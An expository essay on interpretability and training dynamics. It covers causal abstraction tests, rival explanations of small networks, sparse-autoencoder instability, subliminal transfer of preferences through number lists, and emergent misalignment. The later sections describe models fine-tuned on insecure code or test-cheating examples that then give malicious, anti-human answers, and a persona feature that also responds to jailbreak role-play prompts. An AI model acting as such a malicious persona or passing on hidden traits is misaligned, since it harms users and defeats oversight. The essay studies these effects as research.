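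Seeds seem to matter most when the recipe is near the point where an ability first appears. According to Biderman and colleagues, models trained near such a threshold fall into clusters that generalise differently, and studies have linked these clusters to different regions of the loss landscape and to different internal mechanisms. This suggests that a theory of training might predict only that a recipe leads to one of two algorithms, and how often it leads to each. Researchers would still have to test a particular model or examine its internals to find out which algorithm it had learned.

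Underspecified models are by definition hard to tell apart by their accuracy on the usual test. The engineer could instead test the three spam filters by sending each one a message that says only "winner". But as with the bank's network, someone has to think of the test first, and for a model trained on much of the Internet, nobody can list everything that always occurred together in the training text.

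### Whether large models learn the same representations

Some researchers think these differences shrink as models grow. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that large models are converging on similar representations, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If so, someone who studies one model could expect to find much the same in another. But in 2026 Gröger and colleagues found that the evidence for convergence depends on how one measures similarity.

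Suppose, for example, that a network represents each animal by the activity of two units, with the canary at (1, 0) and the salmon at (0.8, 0.6). A second network has the canary at (0, 1) and the salmon at (−0.6, 0.8). The second pair of points is the first pair rotated by 90 degrees, so the angle between the canary and the salmon is the same in both networks, and a measure that compares angles shows no difference. Comparing the units one by one, however, suggests that the networks have little in common, because the first unit responds most strongly to the canary in one network and not at all in the other.

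In a third network, the first unit is ten times as active as in the first network, and the weights leading out of it are a tenth as large, so the outputs are the same as before. But the canary is now at (10, 0) and the salmon at (8, 0.6), so the angle between them has shrunk from about 37 degrees to about 4. This time even the measure based on angles differs between the networks, although no experiment on their outputs could distinguish them.

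Saxe and colleagues proved that two linear networks that learn the same input-output mapping must represent items with the same pattern of similarities if both use the smallest weights that can produce that mapping. In their simulations, two networks that started from different small weights ended up with nearly identical patterns, although their individual units responded quite differently. Two networks that started from large weights gave the same outputs but had different patterns.

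Saxe and colleagues cautiously suggest that this may help explain why people and monkeys show similar patterns of brain activity when they look at the same objects. Perhaps both brains have found efficient solutions to similar problems. Artificial networks can produce the same outputs from different representations, so researchers who claim convergence need to say what has converged. If two models have the same pattern of similarities, a researcher can study either one to learn whether both represent salmon as similar to canaries, but to edit a particular unit she still has to find it in the model she has.

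Interpretability tools can themselves introduce differences. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders with different random starting weights learned different features. Two researchers could therefore produce different lists of features without having found any difference in how a network works. Larger structures look more stable. In a study that followed circuits through training and across model sizes, the high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the specific neurons were not.

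### Questions about a recipe and questions about a run

Biderman and colleagues point out that a researcher who averages over seeds has already decided that the details of any one run are noise. That is the right decision for someone who wants to know what a training recipe tends to produce. For example, an engineer choosing between two architectures for a spam filter should train each several times, because a single run might have been lucky.

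A bank's regulator would be wrong to rely on the training description alone. The bank uses one network to decide on loans, and it doesn't help a rejected applicant that most networks trained the same way would have approved her. If the training description leaves open how a network will treat people from her district, the regulator has to examine the bank's actual network.

People sometimes confuse these questions when they ask which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. Examples that come late in training usually have more influence, so the answer depends on whether they keep the order of the examples fixed. Suppose a spam filter blocks a newsletter, and the last messages it trained on happened to include many newsletters marked as spam. One method estimates what would happen on average if the engineer removed those messages, shuffled the rest and trained the filter again.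 The difference might be small. Another method keeps the actual order and estimates how much those messages affected this filter, and they might turn out to be the main cause. Both results could be correct, but only the second explains why this filter blocked the newsletter.

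## Whether a recovered explanation can be shown to be the right one

A researcher who wants to know why a particular filter blocked a newsletter can study its weights and propose an account of how it works, but she then has to find out whether the account is right. Correct outputs are weak evidence, as the four-entry table for the two-word spam filter showed. Nanda and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering their addition network's activations, but a different account might have predicted the same results.

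Causal abstraction is the main attempt to define exactly what an explanation has to get right. Roughly, an algorithm explains a network if changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To find out whether the network does this, researchers guess which of its activations hold the sum of the first two. They then perform an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy those activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue.

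Say the first input is 2, 3, 4 and the second is 6, 1, 9. If the copied activations hold the sum of the first two numbers, they bring a 7 into the first run, and the network should output 7 + 4 = 11. Other guesses about the same activations predict other outputs:

| What the copied activations hold | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 |
| Sum of the first two numbers | (6 + 1) + 4 | 11 |
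| Sum of the last two numbers | 2 + (1 + 9) | 12 |
| The first number alone | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 6 + 1 + 9 | 16 |
| Sum of the first and third numbers | (6 + 9) + 3 | 18 |

Unlike a probe, the test isn't fooled by a sum that the network never uses, because copying it leaves the output at 9.

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers make many and measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, calls this proportion the interchange intervention accuracy and uses it to measure how closely an algorithm fits the network. With three numbers from 1 to 10, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample.

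Scores below 100% can be hard to interpret. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The paper considers five possible states at a given layer: the model might still hold the three numbers separately, have added any one of the three possible pairs, or have added all three numbers. An algorithm that describes just one of these states may be only partially faithful to the model.

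A network may also spread the partial sum over many units that hold other information too. Researchers then look for a mapping that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, one of which is the partial sum. They make the swap in this list, convert it back into activations, and run the rest of the network. They find the mapping by gradient descent, adjusting it to make as many swaps as possible give the result the algorithm predicts.

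This extra freedom makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a network's middle layer has three units that each hold one of the three numbers, and its next step adds all three at once. The network never works out the sum of the first two. But a researcher can rewrite 2, 3 and 4 as the sum of the first two (5), the difference between them (−1) and the third number (4). If she replaces the 5 with the 7 from the other run and converts back, the units hold 3, 4 and 4, and the network outputs 11, so the guess that it starts by adding the first two numbers passes the test. She could use the same method to "confirm" that the network starts by adding the last two numbers, or the first and third.

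More swaps would reveal the mistake. In this network she can also replace the first number alone and get 13, which she couldn't do if the network had already merged the first two numbers into one. A good explanation should therefore account for everything the layer holds, not just one quantity that behaves as predicted.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two accounts can also conflict because each is true of a different network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks much like Nanda's often add using a different method, which it calls the pizza algorithm.

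On a clock face, 9 + 5 makes 2. The midpoint of a straight line between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint between 8 and 6. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. These pairs all add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7, like a cut across a pizza. Each possible total has its own line, so a network can average the positions of the two numbers and find the answer from the line on which the average falls.

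Averaging is simpler than the multiplication that the clock method needs, but it fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the clock. For example, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre of the pizza, which lies on every cut. The network has to rely on its other clocks for such pairs. In the pizza method, but not in the clock method, a clock's signal weakens as the two numbers get further apart, so an experimenter can distinguish the methods even though both give the right answers.

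Networks switch sharply between the two methods as experimenters vary network width and attention strength. Many networks also run several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Nanda's account may be right about the network he studied, but we can't assume that it describes other networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A network that adds modulo 59 can't use exact remainders in this way, because 59 is prime. But in one pizza network, a group of units responded to roughly every fourth number, which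 is like knowing an approximate remainder. Other groups responded at other spacings, and together the groups determined the answer. The paper found the same pattern in a clock network.

Both descriptions can be correct. Saying that the two networks use approximate remainders describes what they have in common, but predicting how confident a network will be about 10 + 4 requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

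### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

It would be more worrying if rival explanations fitted a single network equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in a network small enough for a computer to list its possible explanations. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three units each, to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on.

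There are several ways to check with simple logic whether exactly one of two switches is on. One is to check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on, check whether only the second is on, and accept either case. These methods always give the same answer, but they are different algorithms because they store different intermediate values.

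Researchers often find a circuit first and then try to interpret it. Méloux and colleagues did this exhaustively. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers by themselves. They then listed the ways to assign each unit a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

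They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places where every swap had the result the algorithm predicted. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for the task and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches on the swapping test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

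These totals are higher than the number of really different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of units as two explanations. They also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so a circuit could qualify even if the intact network relied on other units. Their finding that two different algorithms both passed every swap in the same network is harder to dismiss.

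Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out in their experiments, and they ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit. They think a stricter test would help, one that requires researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. This test would catch the mistake in the three-number example, but it is still unknown whether it would leave only one explanation of their own network.

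### Mappings that do the work themselves

The mapping in the three-number example only added and subtracted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that some mapping will then make a network match any algorithm for its task on every swap, provided that five conditions hold:

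- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends, as with pieces of text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues summarise this by saying that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, which is slightly too strong. The algorithm has to give the right answers, so the theorem doesn't match a spam filter to a method for playing chess. But it does cover every method of filtering spam that gives the same results as the filter and fits inside the network.

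The proof works because the mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Every input produces distinct activations, so the mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would have stored, and write that value in its new list. After a swap, it computes the algorithm's answer and converts the list into activations that make the network give that answer. The network contributes little more than distinct activations for each input and a way to produce each output.

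The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such mappings. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested stores one fact, whether the giver is named first or second, and answers with the other name. If an experimenter swaps in this fact from a sentence where the giver is named first, the model should answer "Kristi".

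The experiments used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the mapping was itself a neural network. It achieved a perfect score on untrained Pythia models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Because they were untrained, the perfect score can't have measured anything they had learned.

Powerful mappings can also hide where a network stores information. In another task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to determine whether both pairs matched or neither did. With simple mappings, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the results of the comparisons were easiest to find in earlier layers. With complicated mappings, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, and the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

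### Limits on the mapping and tests on new names

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add the results. Most researchers who use the swapping test already do this. On the largest Pythia model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect score only after training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues also tried linear mappings on networks whose algorithm they knew. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) had described how to build such a network, by including swaps in the training and rewarding the network when they have the effect that a chosen algorithm predicts. The task involved three facts, *p*, *q* and *r*, and the network had to say whether "*p* and *q*" or "*q* and *r*" was true. One algorithm works out those two combinations and then checks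 whether either holds. A shorter one works out "*p* or *r*" and then checks that *q* is true as well. The approximate scores in the layer where they had built in the algorithm were:

| Algorithm built into the network | Score for that algorithm, linear mapping | Score for the other algorithm, linear mapping | Scores with a complicated mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*p* and *q*", "*q* and *r*" | 100% | 75% | Almost no difference |
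| "*p* or *r*", *q* | 100% | 65% | 100% for both |

The linear test picked out the right algorithm both times, while the unrestricted test couldn't tell the two algorithms apart. But restricting the test to linear mappings assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it, although researchers had found clearly non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. If a large model did store something that way, a linear search could miss it. Linear mappings can also be too permissive, as the three-number example showed. Sutter and colleagues found that their linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the mappings may have learned part of the task.

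Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the mapping's training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, the match with the untrained model disappeared. The trained model still matched perfectly with a complicated mapping and fairly well with a linear one. This test is the best answer to their own theorem, because it distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't without assuming anything about how the model stores information. However, they tried it on only one model size and one task, and the result doesn't show that the test could distinguish between two algorithms for a model that does solve the task.

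In the task with two pairs of items, the researchers also tested an algorithm that copies the first item and leaves all the comparing until the end. If its conditions hold, the theorem implies that some mapping fits this algorithm too, but the trained mappings scored only about 50%. One of them scored over 99% on its training examples when there were just a thousand to memorise, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. A mapping that exists in principle may therefore be too complicated to find, which gives some protection in practice against accepting a wrong explanation.

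### Features that change with the seed

The swapping test requires someone to propose an algorithm first. Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this requirement by learning features from the data, but which features they learn depends on the random seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. An older autoencoder design produced more consistent features than the one that had become standard. They conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the network actually uses.

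Differences between separately trained autoencoders are less damaging than they sound. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a close match in another autoencoder trained separately. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text.

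Even the unstable features weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with known features and found that separate autoencoders could recover the same small region of activation space but divide it up differently. Similarly, two surveyors might map the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Both could locate any tree, but comparing their axes one by one wouldn't show that they had mapped the same field. There is therefore better evidence for a claim that a network uses a certain region than for a claim that it uses a particular direction within it.

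### Whether there is one right explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's ur-explanation, the explanation already contained inside it, is unique. If they are right, there is always exactly one explanation that a faithful account of the network has to match.

Their definitions partly support this. A network produces one series of activations on a given input, so an account that predicts different activations is wrong about that network. This standard would rule out many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted, if those circuits leave out units that affect the rest of the intact network. It would also rule out the perfect scores for untrained models, which have no learned structure to explain.

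A single series of activations can have more than one good summary. Two surveyors could map the same field, one measuring from north and the other from north-east, and produce equally short maps that agree about every tree. Nothing about the field makes either direction more correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be compact as well as faithful, but two explanations can tie on both criteria unless the network itself treats some directions differently from others. Even if only one explanation were right, researchers might not know when they had found it, because the evidence could still fit more than one candidate.

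Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither explanation is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. An autoencoder with more features often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, and on their view there may be no fact about which version is correct.

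This is a good answer for the clock, pizza and remainder explanations, which describe networks in different amounts of detail. It doesn't settle the case of the two switches, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the type of explanation fixed and still found explanations that disagreed about what the same network was computing.

They point out that physics has a similar situation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results for every experiment. If two accounts of a network were related like that, it wouldn't matter which one people used. If they predict different results for some experiment, researchers can run it to tell them apart. Most of the results above therefore count against particular tests, and don't show that translating a network into an algorithm is impossible. In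 several cases, a further test (another swap, a simpler mapping or a new set of names) revealed which explanation was wrong.

In practice, researchers risk ending their tests too early. Two explanations might agree on every prompt anyone has tried, but one might imply that the model will lie to its users in an untested situation. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

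Swaps cannot show what an algorithm is about, no matter how many we make. In the coded spam filter, every swap has the same effect whether item 1 stands for "prize" or "fever".

### Rival accounts of training

Training descriptions may also have this problem. Engineers wrote the training recipe and can look up the objective and the data, but they still have to decide which part of the recipe explains a particular behaviour, and several answers may fit.

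The rewards in the original CoinRun levels fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Similarly, one engineer might think a spam filter blocks a newsletter because users marked other newsletters as spam, while another thinks it does so because the newsletter is worded like an advertisement. The filter's training messages could easily support both explanations.

The engineers could test these explanations by retraining the filter, once without the marked newsletters and once without the advertisements. This is the counterpart of a swap, and people can misread it in similar ways. If either group of messages is enough to make the filter block the newsletter, the filter will still block it when they remove only one group, and they might wrongly conclude that neither matters. They would also need to repeat each run with several seeds.

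Retraining a model to check whether an explanation of it is correct is easy for a small spam filter but very expensive for a large language model. Sutter and colleagues trained each of their mappings for the Pythia models on a million swaps, and all their experiments on those models took about 30 hours on a single processor. Few people outside the largest companies could afford to retrain a frontier model even once.

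## Which description explains surprising results of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means giving a trained model some further training on a modest set of examples. It takes much less computation than retraining the model, so researchers can more easily change the examples and try again. In 2025 researchers reported three cases in which fine-tuning changed language models in ways one wouldn't expect from the examples, or failed to produce changes one would expect. Each case has one explanation in terms of training and another in terms of what the examples mean.

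### Number lists that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the strangest of the three results, which they called subliminal learning. They prompted one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any reply with a visible connection to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student also developed a preference for owls, although it was never given the instruction about them.

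The numbers probably didn't contain a hint about the preference. As an example of such a hint, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes a cat-loving model that writes more nines because people say cats have nine lives. But other models couldn't find the hidden preference in the lists when Cloud and colleagues asked them to. A model also failed to pick up the preference when it merely read the lists in its prompt. And the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student weren't copies of the same model. A different model would also have been trained on text about cats' nine lives, so it should have picked up a hint of that kind.

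Cloud and colleagues instead offered a theorem about a single step of gradient descent. A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, can illustrate it. Suppose the model's preference for owls is measured by an owl score, *u* + 3*v*, and the numbers it outputs depend on a number score, 2*u* + *v*. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

1. One training step raises the teacher's owl score. The gradient of that score is (1, 3), so the weights move by (0.1, 0.3).
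2. The teacher's number score changes as a side effect. It is now 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5.
3. The student takes one step towards matching the number score. Its loss is half the squared difference, so its weights move by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1), which is (0.1, 0.05).
4. The student's owl score is now 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25, although nobody trained it on owls.

This isn't a lucky choice of numbers. Multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add the results, and you get their overlap, 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The overlap determines how much the teacher's training on owls changes its numbers, and it also determines how much the student's training on numbers changes its liking for owls. It therefore enters the calculation twice:

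change in the student's owl score = (learning rate)² × (overlap)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from owls. If the student is a different network, the two overlaps can differ, and their product can be negative:

| Teacher's number score | Student's number score | Change in teacher's number score | Change in student's owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*u* + *v* | 2*u* + *v* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
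| *u* − *v* | *u* − *v* | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3*u* − *v* | 3*u* − *v* | 0 | 0 |
| 2*u* + *v* | *u* − *v* | 0.5 | −0.10 |

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, state the general version. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the table of how strongly each output that the student copies responds to each weight. The student's first step is then proportional to

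*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

Its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to the squared length of *J*Δ, which again can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies, as in the third row of the table. The calculation doesn't involve owls or depend on what the numbers mean.

Zhang and Chen also stress that the theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first step, close to the shared starting point. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and *J* changes along the way.

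### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also devised a version of the experiment with handwritten digits that is small enough to follow every step. Kitkana and Arora (2026) used it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* to test whether the theorem's explanation holds beyond the first step. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare ones. They trained the teacher to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only on random noise, to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

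At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients at the student's current weights: the gradient for its actual training and the gradient for recognising digits, which it wasn't being trained to do. The angle between them averaged about 89.6 degrees, and 90 would mean they were unrelated. But the overlap was positive on 78% of the steps, and its small effect accumulated. When the researchers removed the part of each update that would have helped with digits, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but it learned to match the spare outputs just as well.

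This is the best evidence for the explanation by gradients, because it changes the supposed cause and leaves nearly everything else alone. But Kitkana and Arora needed 10,000 labelled images of digits to work out which part to remove, because the update record alone isn't enough to identify which tiny component of it is about digits.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the mathematics to explain two more facts about this experiment. Students learn more when there are more spare outputs, because each output can reveal only one direction of the teacher's change. Noise works better than real pictures because it activates all of the network's internal units, while pictures of one kind of thing activate only some. Researchers had already observed both facts, so Li, Ying and colleagues explained them but did not predict them.

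Zhang and Chen came closer to predicting the result. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had the student copy only its answers about digits. From the gradients, they calculated how much of the relevant change in the teacher was visible in those answers. For a small ordinary network, about 11% was visible, and the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion. For a simulated quantum network, the figures were 73% and 95%, and for two networks of a type designed for images, both figures were close to zero. The calculation correctly ranked the networks by how much confusion the student picked up, but it did not give the right amounts.

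### Which preferences get through

The theorem fits language models less well. Most researchers fine-tune them with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a correction of rank 8 is built from 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

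The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the user's message. One student learned from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a system prompt that identified the student as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When asked about favourite animals, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same prompt and 13% with no system prompt, not much above the reported baseline of 9%.

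The word "artifact" turned out to be too strong. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect when all the weights were trained, or when plain gradient descent replaced Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer in both conditions when the teacher's preference comes from a vector added to its activations. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that with LoRA, plain gradient descent works at least as well as Adam if the learning rate is several hundred times larger. It also found that training all the weights passed on the preference with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, the reverse of what the earlier results might suggest. Nobody seems to have derived any of these results from the theorem.

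*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic finding for some models but not all, and the strength of the effect varies with the preference and the task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no special preference can also shift a student's preferences, which makes the effect harder to measure.

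Blank and colleagues asked why a student picks up some animals and not others. They measured the average change in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal, and used this as a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students no longer picked up the preference. When they added the vector to a model without any instruction, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the preference. The students had learned a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect.

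This let them predict the result before any fine-tuning. They added the vectors for 16 animals to an untouched model, one at a time, and counted how often it then named that animal as its favourite. The animals it named more often tended to be the ones that students later came to favour, with a correlation of 0.75. The model never named raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't come to favour any of them.

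Blank and colleagues also gave teachers random vectors, which don't represent anything. Students learned these just as they learned the others, but showed no recognisable preference as a result. So the copying doesn't depend on what the vector means. Predicting whether a student will come to prefer cats requires finding out how the vector affects answers about cats.

Hadley and Gultepe tested the explanation by meaning against the explanation by accidents of the weights. They added random noise to all or most of a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the preference passed through sensible associations, such as between cats and nines, the noise should have drowned it out. The noise should have helped if the preference passed through meaningless quirks shared by teacher and student, because it added more of them. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in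 one model and 1.3 times in the other, contrary to what the explanation by meaning predicted. They point out that they tried only one version of this test and that it doesn't prove noise is the cause in ordinary models.

They disagree with Blank and colleagues about how the students learn. In their models, a student learned a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to bias the teacher. If they had used an instruction instead, the student picked up the preference in some more complicated way. The two groups mostly used different models, but it isn't clear whether that explains the disagreement.

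Another of their results resembles the coded spam filter. In one model, the gradients on a steered teacher's numbers pointed slightly towards the vector for the right animal. An auditor could in principle use this to discover what a model would learn from a set of numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe already had the vectors for the candidate animals, and they say they would probably not have identified the signal without those vectors.

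### Insecure code and general malice

In the same year Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some answers that promoted hostility to humans. This is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on similar code without the holes didn't have this effect, and the effect was weaker when the requests for insecure code included an educational reason. The effect depends on the content of the examples, unlike the effect of the number lists.

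One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model could already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that push a model towards harmful answers. The most effective one, named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new character to play.

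Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four openly available models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought its behaviour nearly back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

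The other explanation is that training reaches a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless fits the examples as well as one that is harmful in every domain. As with the original CoinRun levels, the training data don't determine which solution the model learns, so the result depends on which one gradient descent finds first.

An invented example shows how the two explanations fit together. Let *s* be the strength of an existing villain feature that affects answers on every subject, and let *c* be an adjustment that affects only code. Suppose that the insecurity of the code is 3*s* + *c*, that both *s* and *c* start at 0, and that fine-tuning raises the total to 10. The gradient on *s* is always three times the gradient on *c*, so training ends with *s* = 3 and *c* = 1. The model's harmfulness on other subjects is 3*s*, so it rises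 from 0 to 9. The narrow solution, with *s* = 0 and *c* = 10, would fit the examples equally well, but it is about three times as far from the starting point.

In this example, the broad solution is easier because the villain feature already strongly influences code. The persona explanation covers what that feature is and, if Vetter and colleagues are right, which stories it came from. The training explanation covers why fine-tuning uses the feature instead of building something new.

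Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for the narrow solution, but found no convincing run that fitted the examples equally well and behaved clearly better on other subjects. One would expect this if the broad solution is easier to reach, although other schedules might have succeeded. They could also predict how badly a model would answer each test question after the harmful fine-tuning from its activations on those questions beforehand. So the outcome depends a good deal on the model's state before fine-tuning, which a description of the fine-tuning alone leaves out.

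Neither explanation made it obvious that training on bad taste would do the same thing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unpopular opinions about art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model began to give some harmful answers, while one trained on popular opinions did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow takes unpopular opinions as a sign of bad intent. That is possible, but one could find a way to say the same about nearly any examples that turned out to cause harm. Their explanation would be more convincing if someone measured the villain features during this fine-tuning and found that they had grown stronger.

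### Asking for the bad behaviour

In their paper, Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent side effects like these. Their method, inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

In a harmless first test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to other kinds of question. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower-case letters.

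The same method worked against emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the training examples, the fine-tuned models still learned the narrow habit but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. This held for insecure code, unpopular tastes, and examples of cheating on a task's tests. They also report early signs that the method works against subliminal learning.

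They propose an explanation based on what the code implies about its author. Insecure code that nobody asked for suggests that its author means harm, and fine-tuning makes the model more like such an author. If the instruction has already called for a malicious assistant, that accounts for the code, and the model's general character doesn't need to change. This would also explain why fine-tuning does less damage when the insecure code is requested for an educational reason.

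They also propose an explanation in terms of training, which needs only the gradient from the two-word spam filter, *p* − *y*. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01. The gradient is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so training changes the model a lot. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05, about 20 times smaller, so training changes the model little.

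The wording of the instruction helps to test these explanations. An instruction that described the insecure code worked, but an almost identical one that didn't mention any errors in the code did not, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. So putting some fixed text in front of the examples isn't enough, which counts against a third explanation, that the model merely learns to misbehave whenever it sees the text it was trained with. Nief and colleagues' wolf-loving student did behave roughly like that, but insecure code seems to have wider effects than number lists.

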